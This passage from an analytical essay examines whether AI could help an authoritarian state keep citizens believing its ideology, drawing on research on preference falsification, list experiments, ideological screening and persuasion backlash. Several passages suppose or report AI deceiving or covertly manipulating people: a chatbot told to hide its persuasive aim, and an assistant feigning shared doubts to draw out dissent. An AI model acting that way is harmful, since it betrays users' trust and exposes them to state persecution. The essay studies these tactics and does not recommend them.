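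A security minister has an interest in emphasising threats, and the article does not show that AI has cost the party any support. Chen is also complaining about other people flooding China with falsehoods, not about chatbots that answer questions truthfully. But the article does show that states are no longer the only ones who can do this kind of flooding. A few exiles with a good model could produce as much text as a propaganda department, and a censor would have to pick it out from everything ordinary people write.

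### The people who have to know

Even a state that controls information well needs some people who know what it is keeping out. The engineers who prepare thousands of questions for a model to refuse, and the editors who check its output, need to know the forbidden answers. Diplomats, spies and economic planners must follow foreign countries closely, and so acquire the kind of knowledge that Caplan thinks demoralised future Soviet leaders.

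AI might reduce the number of people a state has to expose to outside information. One model could scan the foreign press, compile a list of forbidden topics and test another model against it, with few people seeing the material. Planners could also use AI to identify which foreign technology to copy without learning how foreign engineers live. Earlier censors needed people to do the reading.

Rulers would be the hardest people to insulate from outside information, because they need accurate reports about rival countries. They could have an AI process the reports and give them only instructions, but they would then be relying on it to use information they had chosen not to see. A state without rivals would not face this choice.

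## Finding out what people really believe

A state can shut out most foreign news and still not know who has stopped believing. Premise 5 is that the state can detect doubt before doubters find one another. Amodei thinks AI might detect doubt even in people who have never voiced it.

The main difficulty is that doubters hide their views. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term *preference falsification* for publicly expressing a view one does not privately hold because of social or political pressure. A clerk does this when he applauds speeches he thinks are nonsense. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes a former Nazi who said of opposition to Hitler, "How would anybody know?" The former Nazi explained that what a man said depended on where he was and who was listening, and that his listeners still had to guess why he said it.

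Preference falsification also happens in free countries. Sunstein writes that people recently told him they had never liked diversity programmes but could not say so until now. Some were probably telling the truth. Others may have changed their minds and forgotten their earlier views, or may be hiding their real views now that the pressure comes from the other side.

### Why revolutions surprise rulers

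In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) tries to explain why some of the largest revolutions took almost everyone by surprise. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran went into exile, the CIA concluded in a study that Iran was an island of stability. The following spring Ayatollah Khomeini, who would soon replace the Shah, told close associates that the Shah would suppress the unrest. Early in 1917, weeks before the Tsar fell, Lenin predicted in a speech in Switzerland that his generation would be dead before revolution came to Russia.

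In Kuran's model, people choose which side to support in public by weighing how others will treat them and how much they dislike saying what they do not think. How others treat them depends on how many people are on each side. They ignore the benefits of a change of government, because one person's support is not enough to bring it about.

Let *x* be a person's private view, from 0 (the government's position) to 1 (the opposition's). Let *S* be the share of the public that they expect to side openly with the opposition, counting influential people more heavily. They side with the opposition when

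F(*S*) + N(*x*) > f(1 − *S*) + N(1 − *x*)

*F* is the reward of standing with the opposition's supporters, and *f* is the reward of standing with the government's. Each grows with the size of that crowd. *N* is the satisfaction of being honest, which is greater the closer a person's public position is to their private one. As *S* grows, the left side rises and the right side falls, so many people have a threshold at which they switch. It is low for someone who detests the government, and a devoted supporter may never reach it.

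In the model, rulers have a reason to want sincere belief as well as obedience. When a crowd changes sides, fear and the wish to fit in start to push people to oppose the government, but its sincere supporters still dislike betraying their convictions. Some of the Shah's supporters stayed loyal at great risk even after he had fallen.

An example with ten people shows how a revolt can come without warning. Each person joins a protest once a certain percentage of the group is already protesting, and their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. The person with a threshold of 0 protests alone, because 10 per cent is not enough for anyone else to join.

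If the second person has a bad week and their threshold falls from 20 to 10, they join the first protester. That raises the share protesting to 20 per cent, so the third person joins, then the fourth at 30 per cent, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. The average threshold has only fallen from 47 to 46. If the last person's threshold had fallen from 100 to 30 instead, the average would have dropped to 40, but there would still be only one protester.

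A ruler who knows only the average level of discontent therefore can't tell which of these groups is about to revolt. A ruler who knew each person's threshold could detain the one person willing to protest alone, and then nobody would start. Detaining one person is a much smaller task than keeping ten people loyal to a creed. This fits the Chinese censors' habit of tolerating a good deal of criticism while stopping people from organising.

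In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applies the same idea to Eastern Europe in 1989, where people who hid their dislike of their governments misled even themselves about whether a revolt could succeed. He also thinks revolutionary governments always turn to repression and indoctrination because their leaders have just seen how quickly support can vanish.

The theory is hard to refute because nobody can observe thresholds in advance, and it can fit both a revolution and a quiet year. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) uses computer simulations to test whether the model can explain why such cascades are possible but rare. Simulations can check whether the theory is coherent, but not whether real people behave this way. A low threshold is also different from disbelief, since a sincere communist may join a protest about bread while an unbeliever with a good pension may stay at home.

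### Asking people indirectly

Researchers can estimate how many people hold a dangerous opinion without learning which people hold it. One method is the list experiment. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) describes one conducted in Russia in January 2015. The researchers showed a random half of their sample a list of three politicians and asked how many they supported, but not which. The other half saw the same list with Vladimir Putin added. The first group supported 1.11 politicians on average and the second 1.92. The difference of 0.81 means that about 81 per cent supported Putin. When asked directly, 86 per cent said they did, and the five-point gap was small enough to be due to chance.

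In 2020 and 2021, the lists put Putin's support 9 to 23 percentage points below the direct answers, a much larger gap than in earlier surveys. Hidden opposition may not explain this gap, because people seem to undercount when a list is longer, whoever is on it. The researchers also found a gap for the former Cuban leader Fidel Castro, whom Russians can presumably dislike safely. In March 2021, 56 per cent supported him when asked directly, but only 34 per cent did according to the list. Frye and colleagues conclude that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they cannot rule out some falsification.

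List experiments in China need the same caution. Researchers surveyed about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and another 2,000 that November. In June, 94 per cent said directly that they supported Xi Jinping, but the list estimate was between 65 and 70 per cent. Asked directly, 86 per cent agreed that China's system of government was the best for the country, but the list estimate was only a little over half. The Chinese lists contained statements instead of politicians' names. When Frye and colleagues tried lists of statements in Russia in 2022, support for Castro was 31 points lower than in direct answers, about as large as the typical gap in China.

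In China, only 8 per cent of those who told researchers they would not protest gave fear as the reason. The lists suggested that fear kept nearly 40 per cent of all respondents from protesting. This result is harder to dismiss, because undercounting would have made the 40 per cent figure too low. Some of the gap may come from the wording, because the direct question made people choose between fear and support for the government's policies, and a person can feel both.

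The lists also showed that university graduates supported the government somewhat more than people who had left school early, although the difference was less consistent in the second survey. Soviet emigrants had shown the opposite pattern. If the Chinese result is right, a long education doesn't necessarily turn people against an official ideology, although graduates may have been more supportive because they had better jobs.

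Pollsters can also let people decline to answer. Re: Russia (2025) describes surveys that gave Russians this option when asking about the war in Ukraine. The share who declared their support fell from about 62 per cent in spring 2022 to about 50 per cent in October 2025. Some of the rest may have been undecided or tired of the subject rather than opposed to the war.

A ruler could use these methods to estimate how much doubt there is, but only roughly. With about 1,600 respondents, most of the Russian list estimates had a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. If 1 per cent of the imaginary country's believers lapsed each year and nobody replaced them, belief would fall by less than a point a year and take about a decade to fall by more than that margin. Cutting the margin to one point would require about 160,000 respondents. Even then the ruler would not know who the doubters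 were, because the method works only if nobody can tell what any one person answered.

### What a state can observe about one person

To find individual doubters, a state has to judge people by what they say and do. Public statements are the easiest evidence to collect and the easiest to fake, especially now that AI can draft them.

Conduct is better evidence of belief when it requires a sacrifice. A party member who turns down a better job abroad has given up more than one who attends a rally. But a state that notices such sacrifices will probably reward them, and then ambitious people will make them too. In the late Soviet Union, disaffected graduates did much of the voluntary work.

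Private messages are more candid because people write them for friends, but they are also full of irony, quotation and half-finished thoughts. Someone who writes "another glorious harvest" to her brother may be proud of the harvest or joking about the empty shops, and her brother may be the only person who can tell.

Conversations with a chatbot could show more than any of these. People ask an assistant things they would not ask a colleague, and they often explain why they want to know. But a question about wages abroad could come from a disillusioned worker, a loyal economist or a child with homework. The assistant could try to find out which by asking a follow-up question or pretending to share the user's doubts. Secret police have long used informers for this, and an AI could do it with every user at once. Once people suspected it, they would stop confiding in the assistant, and the state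 would lose its best source on what they believe.

An AI could read all this material, which no human police force could do, but it would still need examples to learn from. Where socialists and conservatives both write openly, developers can train a model on people whose politics they already know. A dictatorship most wants to find people who have successfully hidden their doubts for twenty years, but the examples in its files are people who spoke out, confessed or fled.

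For the same reason, the state would struggle to measure how accurate its system was. If the system clears someone who then never causes trouble, that person may be a believer or may just be hiding their doubts. Interrogating a random sample of people would not settle which, because frightened people make false confessions as well as false denials.

### When doubters are rare

Even a good test for secret doubt can flag more believers than doubters when doubters are rare. Suppose 100,000 of a country's ten million adults secretly doubt the ideology, and a test catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 90,000 doubters and 495,000 of the 9.9 million believers, so only about 15 per cent of the people flagged will be doubters.

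A state's list of unbelievers becomes less reliable as unbelievers become rarer. In the imaginary country with a million unbelievers, the same test would flag 900,000 of them and 450,000 believers, so two-thirds of the list would be correct. If only one person in a hundred were an unbeliever, the test would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.9 per cent of believers for at least half of the list to be correct.

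The state could test people again and act only against those who fail every time. If the errors are independent, so that failing once by mistake makes a person no more likely to fail by mistake again, this works very well:

| Tests a person must fail | Doubters flagged | Believers flagged | Share of the list who are doubters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90,000 | 495,000 | 15% |
| Two | 81,000 | 24,750 | 77% |
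| Three | 72,900 | about 1,240 | 98% |

The price is that 27,100 doubters escape, compared with 10,000 after a single test.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, though. A sarcastic believer, or a trade official who reads about foreign wages for work, would probably be flagged again next month for the same reason. Suppose half of the 495,000 believers flagged by mistake have a lasting trait that makes them fail every time. After two tests, only about 24 per cent of the people on the list would be doubters. A third test would lower that share slightly, because it would clear about 6,000 more believers but also lose about 8,000 more doubters. If every error had a lasting cause, repeating the test would give the same results.

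To make the errors more independent, the state would have to use different kinds of evidence, such as messages in one test and spending in another. That would help it judge the sarcastic believer correctly, but would help less with a doubter who is careful about everything.

The harm from false alarms depends on what the state does with the list. If it only gives the people on it an extra conversation with a persuasive AI, the 495,000 mistakes do little more than waste some time. If it dismisses or imprisons them, it will punish more than five believers for every doubter it punishes.

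Testing officials is easier in one respect, because there are fewer of them and a ruler may not mind some injustice. Suppose 100 of a country's 1,000 most senior officials are doubters. The same test would catch 90 of them and wrongly flag 45 of the others, and a ruthless leader could replace all 135. But people reach the top partly by being good at sounding loyal, so a test that catches 90 per cent of doubters among the public would probably catch a smaller share among senior officials.

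### Why watched people learn to perform

People change their behavior once a state starts testing their beliefs. If the police question people who look up wages abroad, others will stop looking them up, including those who still want to know. The test will then flag fewer people, and the government may take this as a sign that belief is growing. Each arrest also gives the public a clue about what the state is looking for.

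Sincere believers have to perform too. A loyal party member who is naturally quiet will notice that quiet people attract attention, and will start to applaud louder. After a few years of monitoring, loyal and disloyal people may look more alike than they did before it began.

The economist Ronald Wintrobe called the general problem the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler's power to punish them, the less they tell him what they think, so he can't tell whether they praise him out of admiration or fear.

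AI weakens the dilemma to some extent, because it can study behavior that people don't think of as political. A man may watch his words at work and forget that his phone records how quickly he switches off the leader's speeches. Secret monitoring also gives people less reason to feign loyalty. But a state that keeps its methods secret can't use them openly, for example by telling a woman that she lost her promotion because of what she watched. Citizens could also use AI to hide their views. Someone with a private copy of a model could ask it to check a letter for anything that sounds disloyal before sending it.

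Preference falsification also helps the ruler as long as it lasts. In the ten-person example, nearly everyone stays at home because the others do. The ruler would like to learn each person's private view without anyone else learning it. A survey of how many people doubt the ideology would be dangerous if it leaked, and the officials who prepared it would already have seen the results.

### Students and officials in China

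Several Chinese academics want universities to use AI to track what students believe. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Research on the Intrinsic Mechanism and Innovative Mechanism of Artificial Intelligence Empowering*, propose building a profile of each student from classroom performance, online speech and daily behaviour. The system would look for "ideological deviations", such as doubts about the party's version of history, and warn teachers so they could correct the student early.

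The evidence that this would work is weak. In a pilot at local universities, "ideological identity" averaged 81.5 out of 100 with AI-based teaching and 68.5 with traditional teaching. But 60 per cent of the score came from questionnaires, 20 per cent from platform use and 20 per cent from experts' assessments of behaviour. A student who gave the expected answers and logged in often would score well whatever he believed. There is also a proposal to measure patriotism partly by how often students take part in activities. The only result given for the early detection of deviations is a change from "qualified" to "excellent", with no numbers.

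Little of this exists, according to Zeng and Zhang. They report that fewer than a quarter of universities have a full AI platform for political education and that profiling is extremely rare. They also admit that general-purpose AI is not accurate enough at identifying deviations and can easily misjudge or miss students.

Other proposals are vaguer. In *Digital and Intelligent Technology Empowers the Connotative Development of Ideological and Political Courses in Universities*, Yuan Zhonghai imagines AI that records students' fieldwork and maps their "ideological trajectories" for use in class. In *Artificial Intelligence Empowers the Paradigm Shift in Ideological and Political Education*, Yuan and Huang want strict control over data about students' "ideological trends" and teachers who learn to judge those trends with AI. They name AI assistants already in use, including a study partner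 at Tsinghua University and a political education assistant at Huazhong University of Science and Technology. These examples show that students talk to such systems, but not that anyone uses the conversations to assess their loyalty.

The Communist Party has published rules for its own officials that rely on human judgement. Its Central Committee adopted a resolution on party discipline on 29 October 2026 and published it three days later, according to Xinhua's *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2026). In the Chinese text, also distributed by Xinhua, the leadership admits that the ideals of a few members and officials, some of them senior, have wavered or disappeared. It orders the party to identify "two-faced people" accurately and remove them.

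A passage in the resolution calls for judging an official's "party spirit" by how the person deals with crises and difficulties, and by their daily work, remarks, social contacts and family life. Assessors should also ask superiors, colleagues and subordinates, and find out what the public thinks. The passage does not mention AI. The leadership also wants closer checks on officials' personal disclosures and on family wealth that their income cannot explain (Reuters, *China Communist Party tightens discipline and loyalty*, 2026).

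Xi Jinping told the party's discipline commission in January 2026 to promote officials who are truly loyal and the same inside as out, according to Xinhua. In December 2026, Hou Bohan explained in the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, why such officials are hard to identify. He wrote that political quality lies deep in a person's thoughts and that two-faced people are especially good at hiding. He recommended watching officials on and off the stage, during and after working hours, and visiting their former workplaces.

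These methods are much older than AI and have familiar weaknesses. A subordinate may praise a boss he fears, and a colleague may denounce a rival. Party agencies may well use AI for vetting without announcing it. But after more than a decade of discipline and loyalty campaigns, the leadership still says publicly that it has not fundamentally solved the problem of ideological impurity. This suggests it does not yet have a reliable test.

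### If rulers could read minds

Suppose the rulers had a device that read every citizen's mind continuously and without error. This is more than anyone expects from AI, so better surveillance would not solve any problems the rulers still had.

The device would end false alarms and make it pointless to pretend to believe. The ruler could promote only people who meant what they said. He could also see each person's threshold for joining a protest, including when the second person in the ten-person example moved from 20 to 10. Protests could still surprise him, because whether people join depends on what they expect others to do. A rumour that soldiers have refused to fire can change those expectations within an hour, so the police would have to respond faster than the rumour spread.

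Officials who saw the results of measuring people's beliefs would learn how many had stopped believing in the ideology. If the number was high, they might start to wonder which side to be on. A ruler could let only an AI see the results, but then he would have to trust the AI.

Identifying doubters also doesn't change their minds. In the imaginary country, the device would produce a list of 90,000 lapsed believers in the first year. The state would still have to win them back or replace them. Imprisoning them would stop them from spreading their doubts but would not make them believe again.

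The threat of punishment might do more, because people can't stop doubting on command but can avoid whatever makes them doubt. Someone who knows that the device is always on may refuse to read a troubling article, or think about something else when a speech makes no sense. With practice, some people would probably keep their faith this way. Ordinary policing couldn't achieve this because it reaches only words and actions. For other people, trying not to think about a question might keep it on their minds.

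The rulers would also have to decide what counts as belief. The device would show that Igor, the 1970s Komsomol organiser, was sick of the league's formalism but sincerely devoted to the common good. A strict ruler might dismiss him and lose a man who worked hard for the cause. Rulers relying on a mind-reading device in 1985 could have made a more serious mistake by choosing Gorbachev as leader, because it would have shown that he truly believed in socialism, if Kotkin and Djilas are right about him.

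## Resistance and backlash

A state that argues with its citizens, censors their news and tests their loyalty may drive away people who would otherwise have kept believing. Premise 6 is that these efforts do not create more resistance than they remove. Suppose that regular sessions with an AI in the imaginary country halved the number of believers who lapse each year, from 90,000 to 45,000. If the sessions also alienated one believer in 200, the state would lose another 45,000 people and the gain would be cancelled. A trial that reports only average effects could easily miss so small a group.

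"Backlash" can mean at least four things. Imagine a woman whom the state summons to a monthly session with its AI. She may resent the pressure and argue back, which psychologists call *reactance*. She may leave with stronger doubts, which is a *backfire effect*. She may stop trusting the AI on any subject. Or she may join others in refusing to attend. Any of these can happen without the rest. For example, she might find the AI's facts convincing and still resent having to be there.

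### Knowing that someone wants to persuade you

The psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory of reactance in 1966. He proposed that when people feel their freedom to think or act as they choose is threatened, they want to restore it, sometimes by doing what is forbidden. The urge is stronger when the freedom matters more to them or the pressure is heavier. Researchers look for signs of it in anger and counterarguing, which means thinking of objections to a message.

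*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) measured both in a trial with 1,500 UK adults. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, which was instructed to argue for a policy on behalf of a campaign and to hide that aim. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw both the label and those instructions.

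Opinions moved by 12.6 points in the group without a notice and 13.1 points in the group with only the label, so the label made no meaningful difference. The label gave people almost no new information, because at least 98 per cent of every group realised they were talking to an AI. In the group that saw the instructions, opinions moved by only 6.3 points. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also cite earlier studies in which labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, and conversations were about equally persuasive whether people thought they were talking to a human or an AI.

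People who had seen the instructions counterargued more, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and found the chatbot colder and more manipulative. But they were not reliably angrier, and average anger stayed near the bottom of the scale in all three groups. Participants who had opposed the policy from the start were angrier and counterargued more than the others, so a state should expect the most resistance from the people it wants to convert.

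People can resist AI persuasion without seeing the AI's instructions. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some participants a short, general warning before they talked to an AI about politics. Participants read that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that a model may present only one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings cut the change in people's views by 48 per cent (margin of error 37 to 60). Adding which side the AI would take to the warning made no detectable difference. The warnings did not significantly lower people's trust in generative AI in general.

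The warning may have reduced persuasion by more than 48 per cent. The AI nearly always argued against the participant's starting position, and people with strong opinions tend to give a slightly milder answer the second time even without persuasion. Some of the 8.4-point change among unwarned people was therefore probably not due to the AI, and no warning could have prevented that part.

Warnings do not always work so well. In the online shop studied in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), some customers learned in advance that the chatbot would promote certain products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside those products. The researchers concluded that such notices do not appear to be enough to make people recognize the persuasion. Shoppers may be less on guard than people discussing politics, or may not mind advertising if they like the product.

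A state probably wouldn't label its own propaganda with a warning, but citizens summoned to a session about the official creed know its purpose. The chatbot in the UK trial used the most effective prompt from the 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, which included an instruction to hide the AI's goal. An AI that speaks openly for the state might therefore be only about half as persuasive as those trials suggest. It could be more persuasive if people got used to the sessions and stopped being wary. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the effect of their notice might also weaken with repetition.

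A state could avoid this by hiding its message in an everyday assistant, but then a warning would tell users something they didn't already know. If the American result holds elsewhere, exiles or a banned church could make the state's AI much less persuasive with a one-paragraph warning, which is far easier to smuggle in than a computer that can run a rival model.

The warning might be less useful against an AI that adapts to signals people do not know they are giving. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) studies AI persuasion that secretly responds to a listener's physical reactions. The paper notes that telling people about the sensing might alert them to the tactic without revealing when or how the AI changed a particular reply. For example, a citizen could know that her phone measured her pulse without knowing which sentences the AI had changed in response.

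### Refuting critics in advance

A warning can also include a weakened form of an argument and a refutation of it, so that people have a reply ready when they meet the full version. Psychologists call this *inoculation*, by analogy with a vaccine. For example, a teacher might tell pupils that critics will one day point to higher wages abroad, and then show them a foreign family's budget in which higher rent takes up most of the extra pay.

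Much of the interest in inoculation comes from people who want to protect the public from falsehoods. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a design for an AI that detects manipulation in conversations with other AIs, cites research finding that inoculation can make people in different cultures less susceptible to misinformation. But the method works against any kind of argument, including true ones. A ruling party can inoculate believers against its critics, much as religious teachers have long described heresies in order to refute them. It could also issue Orchinik and Rand's warning about foreign chatbots, which would presumably make people more resistant to honest foreign chatbots as well as dishonest ones.

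AI could help the state decide what to refute, because the questions people ask AI assistants show which doubts are spreading. The state could then give each believer a reply to the objection they are most likely to hear next.

The drawback of inoculation is that it tells people about the objection. In a country that keeps out nearly all foreign news, most pupils might otherwise never have learned that wages are higher abroad. Inoculation therefore makes more sense for a state whose censorship lets more foreign news through. The refutation also has to remain convincing when people hear the real argument. If a textile worker was taught that rent abroad takes most of the difference in wages and later finds that it takes a third, she has a new reason to distrust her teachers.

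### The search for the backfire effect

AI persuasion would be counterproductive if arguing with doubters made them doubt more. The best-known evidence that this can happen is a 2010 article by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. In one experiment, students read a mock news story suggesting that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion, and some of them also read a correction. Among the conservatives, who numbered only 33, the share who agreed that Iraq had such weapons was 32 per cent without the correction and 64 per cent with it.

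Larger studies did not find the same thing. Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. The issues included divisive subjects where backfire seemed most likely, but none of the corrections made people's beliefs less accurate. Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, reported that an earlier version, covering 36 issues, found a backfire effect only for the Iraqi weapons, and that the effect disappeared when the researchers used simpler wording.

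Poor measurement may explain some apparent backfire effects. In *Backfire effects after correcting misinformation are strongly associated with reliability*, Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2021) examined how consistently people answer the same question on different occasions. If their answers vary a lot, some people will rate a false claim as more believable after a correction by chance.

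Nyhan himself now thinks that researchers and journalists exaggerated the original finding. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), he writes that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate. So a state has little reason to fear that its arguments will generally backfire, but facts from abroad will also generally have some effect on people who believe its ideology.

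However, those facts may do less damage than a censor fears. A later review, *Factual corrections* (Porter and Wood, 2024), finds that backfire is exceedingly rare but that corrections mostly have little or no influence on people's wider attitudes. A believer might accept that last year's harvest was poor and remain loyal to the party. The disillusioned communists Hollander studied also put up with a great deal of contrary evidence before they gave up on communism.

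These experiments tested isolated facts in open societies, and even 10,100 people are too few to rule out a backfire effect in one person in 200. But the results make it unlikely that backfire is the main danger to premise 6.

### Propaganda that lowers trust but discourages protest

Propaganda can make people think less of a government even if it doesn't backfire on any particular belief. In *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*, Huang (2018) tested this in China in April 2016 with 598 people recruited online. Some read a poem by a Xinhua editor that idolised Xi Jinping, others read a vicious editorial about Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon who had criticised the government, and others read a report that 95 per cent of overseas viewers were satisfied with state television's New Year gala. A control group read none of these.

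People who read the poem rated the government's responsiveness about 9 points lower than the control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100, and were about 6 points more interested in moving abroad. The editorial had a smaller effect on readers' overall opinion of the regime, and the report on the gala, which used the blandest language, had no clear effect. But all three made people less willing to join a protest, by about 7 points on average.

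Huang explains this as signalling. People infer that a government must be powerful if it can make a whole country sit through absurd praise of its leader, so they conclude that protesting would be dangerous. They obey the government more, even though they like it less. The propaganda may also have reminded participants to be careful about what they told a survey. In either case, it increased outward conformity without increasing belief.

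No group in Huang's study came to view the regime more favourably after seeing heavy-handed propaganda, not even people who began with strong national pride. Such propaganda may still suit a ruler who only wants obedience, at least while he really is powerful. *How Soft Propaganda Persuades* contrasts it with subtler material meant to win people over.

AI may remove one of the reasons for crude propaganda. Huang suggests that low-level officials produce it partly because it is easier than writing something convincing, but a language model can write a moving story about a village doctor as easily as a slogan. However, a ruler who replaces every slogan with a story also gives up the display of power that deterred people from protesting.

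Subtle propaganda can still fail when the official line changes. *Twisted tongue* examines how people responded after China reversed its strict COVID policy. Inconsistent soft propaganda lowered their opinion of how the government had handled the disease. Hard propaganda in favour of reopening became less effective at deterring protest, because it strengthened people's belief that protesters had been right. An AI that had spent two years explaining to each citizen why the old policy was essential would have the same problem, and citizens might have kept records of what it had told them.

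Trust can also suffer when people catch the state lying. In 1989 thousands of East Germans were leaving the country, and state television misreported the crisis. Many households could also watch West German television, but the signal did not reach some areas. *Sometimes Less Is More* (2019), a summary by Christian Gläßel and Katrin Paula for the American Journal of Political Science, describes how they used this difference. They combined 17,551 ratings of state media from weekly East German surveys with daily records of West German news coverage. People who could see the Western reports strongly disapproved of the censored news at home.

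The ratings concerned television programmes, so they do not show how many viewers lost faith in socialism or joined a demonstration. But they suggest that a censor's lies are most dangerous to the regime when people can check them, so premise 6 partly depends on premise 4. Gläßel and Paula think the risk of backlash also helps explain why Chinese censors leave so much criticism online. This is compatible with the evidence that those censors concentrate on stopping people from organising, since a government may have both reasons.

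### Bans that people work around

Visible censorship can draw people to the banned material, as Margaret Roberts told Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. She and Will Hobbs found in a study of China that a ban can also help people reach forbidden information even when it does not make them curious or angry about what the government has banned.

China suddenly blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during mass protests in Hong Kong. Hobbs and Roberts counted people who posted from mainland China with their location attached. The daily average fell from about 6,400 to 3,400, so a little over half carried on. They needed software to get around the block, and one such app rose from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China in a single day.

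That software opened every other blocked site too. Sign-ups to Twitter from mainland China rose more than sixfold on the day of the block, according to location data. The new users mostly followed entertainers and sports stars. But within days some users were discussing the Hong Kong protests, and views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages, including those about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, rose sharply.

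Hobbs and Roberts expect a ban to backfire when it is sudden, when people have no good substitute, and when the state rarely punishes evasion. A patient censor can avoid all three conditions. China slowed down Google's services for years before blocking them completely, which gave people time to move to Chinese alternatives. AI would make substitutes easier to provide, for example by translating and adapting foreign entertainment and removing the politically sensitive parts.

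Some things, such as a people's own language, have no substitute. Between 1917 and 1923, many American states restricted foreign languages in schools, and Ohio and Indiana passed laws aimed specifically at German. In *Backlash*, Fouka (2016) followed children of German immigrants near the borders of Ohio and Indiana with Michigan and Kentucky, which had no such laws. She measured the difference between those who were of school age when the bans applied and older people, then compared that difference across states.

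Bans on German in American schools after the First World War seem to have strengthened the German identity of the children affected. These children were later 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to marry within their ethnic group and 7 to 9 points less likely to volunteer for the American army in the Second World War. They also gave their own children more German names, a shift about as large as that from Ted to Adelbert. The published article, Fouka's *Backlash* (2020), reports effects in the same directions.

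The reaction was stronger where Germans were a smaller share of the population and where more people belonged to the Lutheran church, which ran many German schools. It was weaker or reversed among people with only one German parent. Fouka argues that committed parents made up for what schools no longer taught, especially where their children would not pick up German ways from neighbours. Families and congregations could resist in this way without a protest movement.

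An average across all immigrants would have hidden this backlash. SIOE, an academic society for the study of institutions, describes another study in which English-only school laws had very little effect on immigrant children overall, including on whether they served in the war. Such policies also don't always provoke a backlash. In *Language policies in education and the possibility of identity backlash*, Fouka (2023) counts nineteenth-century France among the successes, and Turkey's secularisation of schools and Prussia's attempt to impose German among the cases of backlash. She concludes that a state is more likely to succeed if people can realistically meet its demands, gain a lot by doing so and face strict enforcement.

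A rich state with AI could meet those conditions better than Ohio did. It could tutor every child patiently in the official language and reward those who learned it. It could also monitor what parents taught at home, but this would be much more intrusive than closing a German class. The parents who cared most would be the most likely to resent it.

### How hard people are to persuade

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are not gullible, because they check what they hear against what they already believe and consider who is speaking and what reasons the speaker gives. In his view, propaganda therefore works mainly when it tells people what they were already inclined to accept, and mostly fails when it contradicts their interests or experience. He also thinks people often profess strange beliefs without acting on them.

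Some of the AI results fit poorly with this view. In the experiments with expert persuaders, nearly half of the people who opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also larger among people who initially supported the policy less. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the lead at 8.7 points for people at the 25th percentile of initial support and 3.7 points for those at the 75th, though people who already agreed had less room to move. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims, a kind of checking that Mercier thinks people do fairly well.

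Other results fit his view better. He expects good arguments to change minds, and an AI that supplies dozens of relevant facts is offering arguments rather than slogans. Most of the change also faded once people returned to their daily lives. A warning that the speaker might have a motive halved the effect.

The trials did not test the hardest part of his claim, because no participant was asked to disbelieve something they could see for themselves. A British volunteer gives up little by changing her mind about a distant policy, but a Soviet shopper facing an empty counter would have needed a much better argument to believe that the shops were full. If Mercier is right about experience, AI would keep people believing in promises of prosperity only if the prosperity arrived. It would be better at maintaining belief in claims that people cannot check, such as those about events before they were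 born or the intentions of a foreign government.

### Whether quiet persuasion would avoid backlash

In most of these studies, people reacted to something they could notice, such as a chatbot's secret instructions, an absurd poem or an app that stopped working overnight. An AI that persuaded people gradually could give them much less to notice. Hidden in an everyday assistant, it could change the subject when someone got annoyed and never ask for more agreement than the person was ready to give. This would probably avoid most reactance as long as people did not know it was happening.

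A state would struggle to keep a programme of personalised AI persuasion secret from ten million adults, because they talk to one another. If the AI assistant told a farmer that the creed would protect his land and a labourer that it would share the land out, one conversation between them could expose the programme. The state could make everyone the same promises, but it would lose some of the advantage of tailoring the message to each person.

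The evidence on what would happen if the persuasion were exposed is mixed. People in the UK trial who knew the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted tougher penalties for the campaign. But *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports that the great majority of shoppers kept the book they had chosen even after being told what the chatbot had been trying to do. Citizens who learned that the state had quietly shaped their views might be furious and still hold many of those views.

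A state also cannot make all its methods unobtrusive, because it declares an official creed openly and usually enforces it with school lessons, ceremonies and punishments. Premise 6 is plausible for persuasion, since AI conversations seem to win over more people than they repel. It is much less secure for sudden bans, crude praise of the leader and pressure on families, and a ruler who stopped using these would have to rely more on persuasion.

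Most of the persuasion experiments took place in Britain and the United States, where participants faced no penalty for resisting. They could call a chatbot manipulative and still be paid. German-Americans had their own churches and private schools, and in 1923 the Supreme Court struck down the language restrictions in private schools. A dictatorship could close the schools and ignore the court. These cases may therefore overstate how much open resistance a dictatorship would face.

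Hidden resistance is harder to judge, because fear can stop people from complaining about a compulsory session without making them resent it any less. Huang's Chinese participants became less willing to protest even as their opinion of the regime fell.

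## Passing a creed to the next generation

Believers die, so even if AI kept every believer from lapsing, a creed would eventually disappear unless children adopted it. Premise 7 is that children do adopt it. Suppose people in the imaginary country live for 60 years after coming of age. About 167,000 of its ten million adults then die each year, and the same number of young people replace them. To keep nine adults in ten believing, the state needs about 150,000 of those young people to be believers each year, even if no adult ever lapses.

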